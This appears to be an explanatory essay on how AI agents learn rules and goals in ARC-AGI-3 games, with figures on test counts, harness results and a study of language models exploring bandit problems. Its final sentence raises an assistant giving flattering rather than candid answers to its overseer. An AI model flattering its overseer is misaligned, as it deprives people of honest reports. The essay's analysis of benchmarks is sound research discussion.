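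Suppose an agent has a list of N possible rules, one of which is true, and each test has two possible results. If the agent can always find a test for which half of the remaining rules predict one result and half predict the other, it needs about log₂ N tests, or 20 for a million rules. If each test can rule out only one rule, the agent may need N − 1 tests, or 999,999 for the same list. MERL's bound on mistakes also grows in proportion to N, because it has to hold for lists where no test can rule out more than one rule.

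When results are noisy, an agent needs many tests even if it chooses them well. The last column below gives a lower bound on the number it needs to identify the true rule with 95% reliability when each result is right only 60% of the time.

| Possible rules (N) | Each test halves the list | Each test rules out one rule | Results right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | up to 9 | at least 100 |
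| 1,000 | 10 | up to 999 | at least 320 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | up to 999,999 | at least 640 |

An action in ARC-AGI-3 can rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, because its result is an entire image rather than a yes or no. Suppose each of five keys has one of eight visible effects, such as moving a block left or rotating it. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations, but the agent can find the right one by pressing each key once.

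The goal is harder to learn than what the keys do. If any of 100 arrangements of the blocks might complete the level, building one and seeing nothing happen rules out only that one, so an agent with no reason to favor any arrangement would need about 50 attempts on average.

Prior knowledge makes this search much shorter. If the agent's best guess has a 50% chance of being right, its next guess 25%, and each later guess half the chance of the one before, it needs about two attempts on average. The designers made such guesses possible by building every game from a few basic ideas. Objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things may fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals of their own. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". A player who sees a shape beside an outline of the same shape will probably try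 putting the shape into the outline.

Prior knowledge helps an agent only in games where that knowledge applies. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 with a harness built by Duke University researchers, and 0% without it. On the game bp35, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness.

### Testing rules instead of searching

Early entrants relied more on search than on reasoning. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program scored 12.58%. It learned to predict which actions would change the image, to avoid wasting moves. The runner-up, which built a map of the states it had visited, scored 6.71%. Both depended on exploring enough of the game to come across a winning sequence of moves.

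Later systems write down explicit rules and test them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check its predictions against everything observed so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4% with the same model. The comparison favors the new method because games that scored below 80 got a second run at a higher reasoning setting and the better result counted, so the score leaves out the actions from the discarded run.

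When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote similar programs without a harness designed around that method. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used this approach with an open model on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the Foundation's offline competition. The agent tests its ideas with short batches of actions. It records confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files, so it doesn't have to test them again after its working memory fills up. The model's weights don't change during the test games, so everything it learns about a game is held in its context and these files.

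Ruling out a hypothesis after one failure is risky even in a deterministic game. Some games have hidden state, so the same key can have different effects on two screens that look identical. An agent that sees this might discard a rule that is right but incomplete. It should look for a hidden cause before it gives up the rule or treats the difference as noise.

### Language models and noisy choices

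Bandit problems test a different ability, because one result is almost no evidence of which option is best. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested whether language models could handle these problems without extra training. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 read a description of the problem and a record of their earlier choices and rewards, then chose again. In the harder version, one of five options gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%, and the model had 100 choices.

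Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when the prompt told it to reason step by step and gave it each option's average so far, which other software had calculated. In many of the other combinations of model and prompt, the model settled on an option early and never returned to the best one. In others, it kept choosing all the options about equally often and made little use of what it had seen.

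No method could have reliably identified the best option in so few trials. By the formula behind Track-and-Stop, an agent needs about 300 trials on average to be 95% sure which option is best with these payoffs. The models erred by stopping their search while the evidence was still weak, or by not acting on the evidence they had.

Those models are several generations old, so their failures are poor evidence about current ones. But high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show that current models have overcome the problem. An agent that trusts a single observation will do well in a deterministic game, but in a bandit problem it may drop the best option after one unlucky result.

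### What the games leave out

The Foundation chose its games partly because they were easy to learn. It tested 414 candidates with people and kept 135, revising or excluding those that too few people could solve. Some people could work out the rules of the remaining games within about 20 minutes using ordinary intuitions. Nobody selects workplaces or computer networks for being easy to learn, so an agent may start there with a longer list of possible rules, or a list that leaves out the true one.

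Training on similar games could also make a model look better at learning than it is. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that this probably happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. While solving a puzzle from those tests, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used their numbering of colours, although its instructions had not mentioned it. The Foundation keeps 110 of the ARC-AGI-3 games private and made them different from the public ones. It uses half of the private games to test models through their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. A model that has practised on thousands of similar games begins with a shorter list of likely rules, so its action count partly reflects feedback it received during training.

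Mistakes in the games have minor consequences. A player can lose a life, waste moves or rule out the shortest route with an early choice, but can then restart the level or, in many games, press an undo key. An agent can therefore press every key to see what it does, which would be reckless in work where a key might delete a customer's files. The human baseline has the same limitation, because people also explore more freely when nothing is at stake.

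The agent can also check its guess about the goal, because the next level begins only when it has done what the designers wanted on the current one. If two theories of the goal agree on the first five levels and differ on the sixth, the agent can learn there which is wrong, because following the wrong theory won't complete the level. An assistant that can't tell whether its overseer wants candid or flattering answers gets no such signal, because the conversation continues either way.
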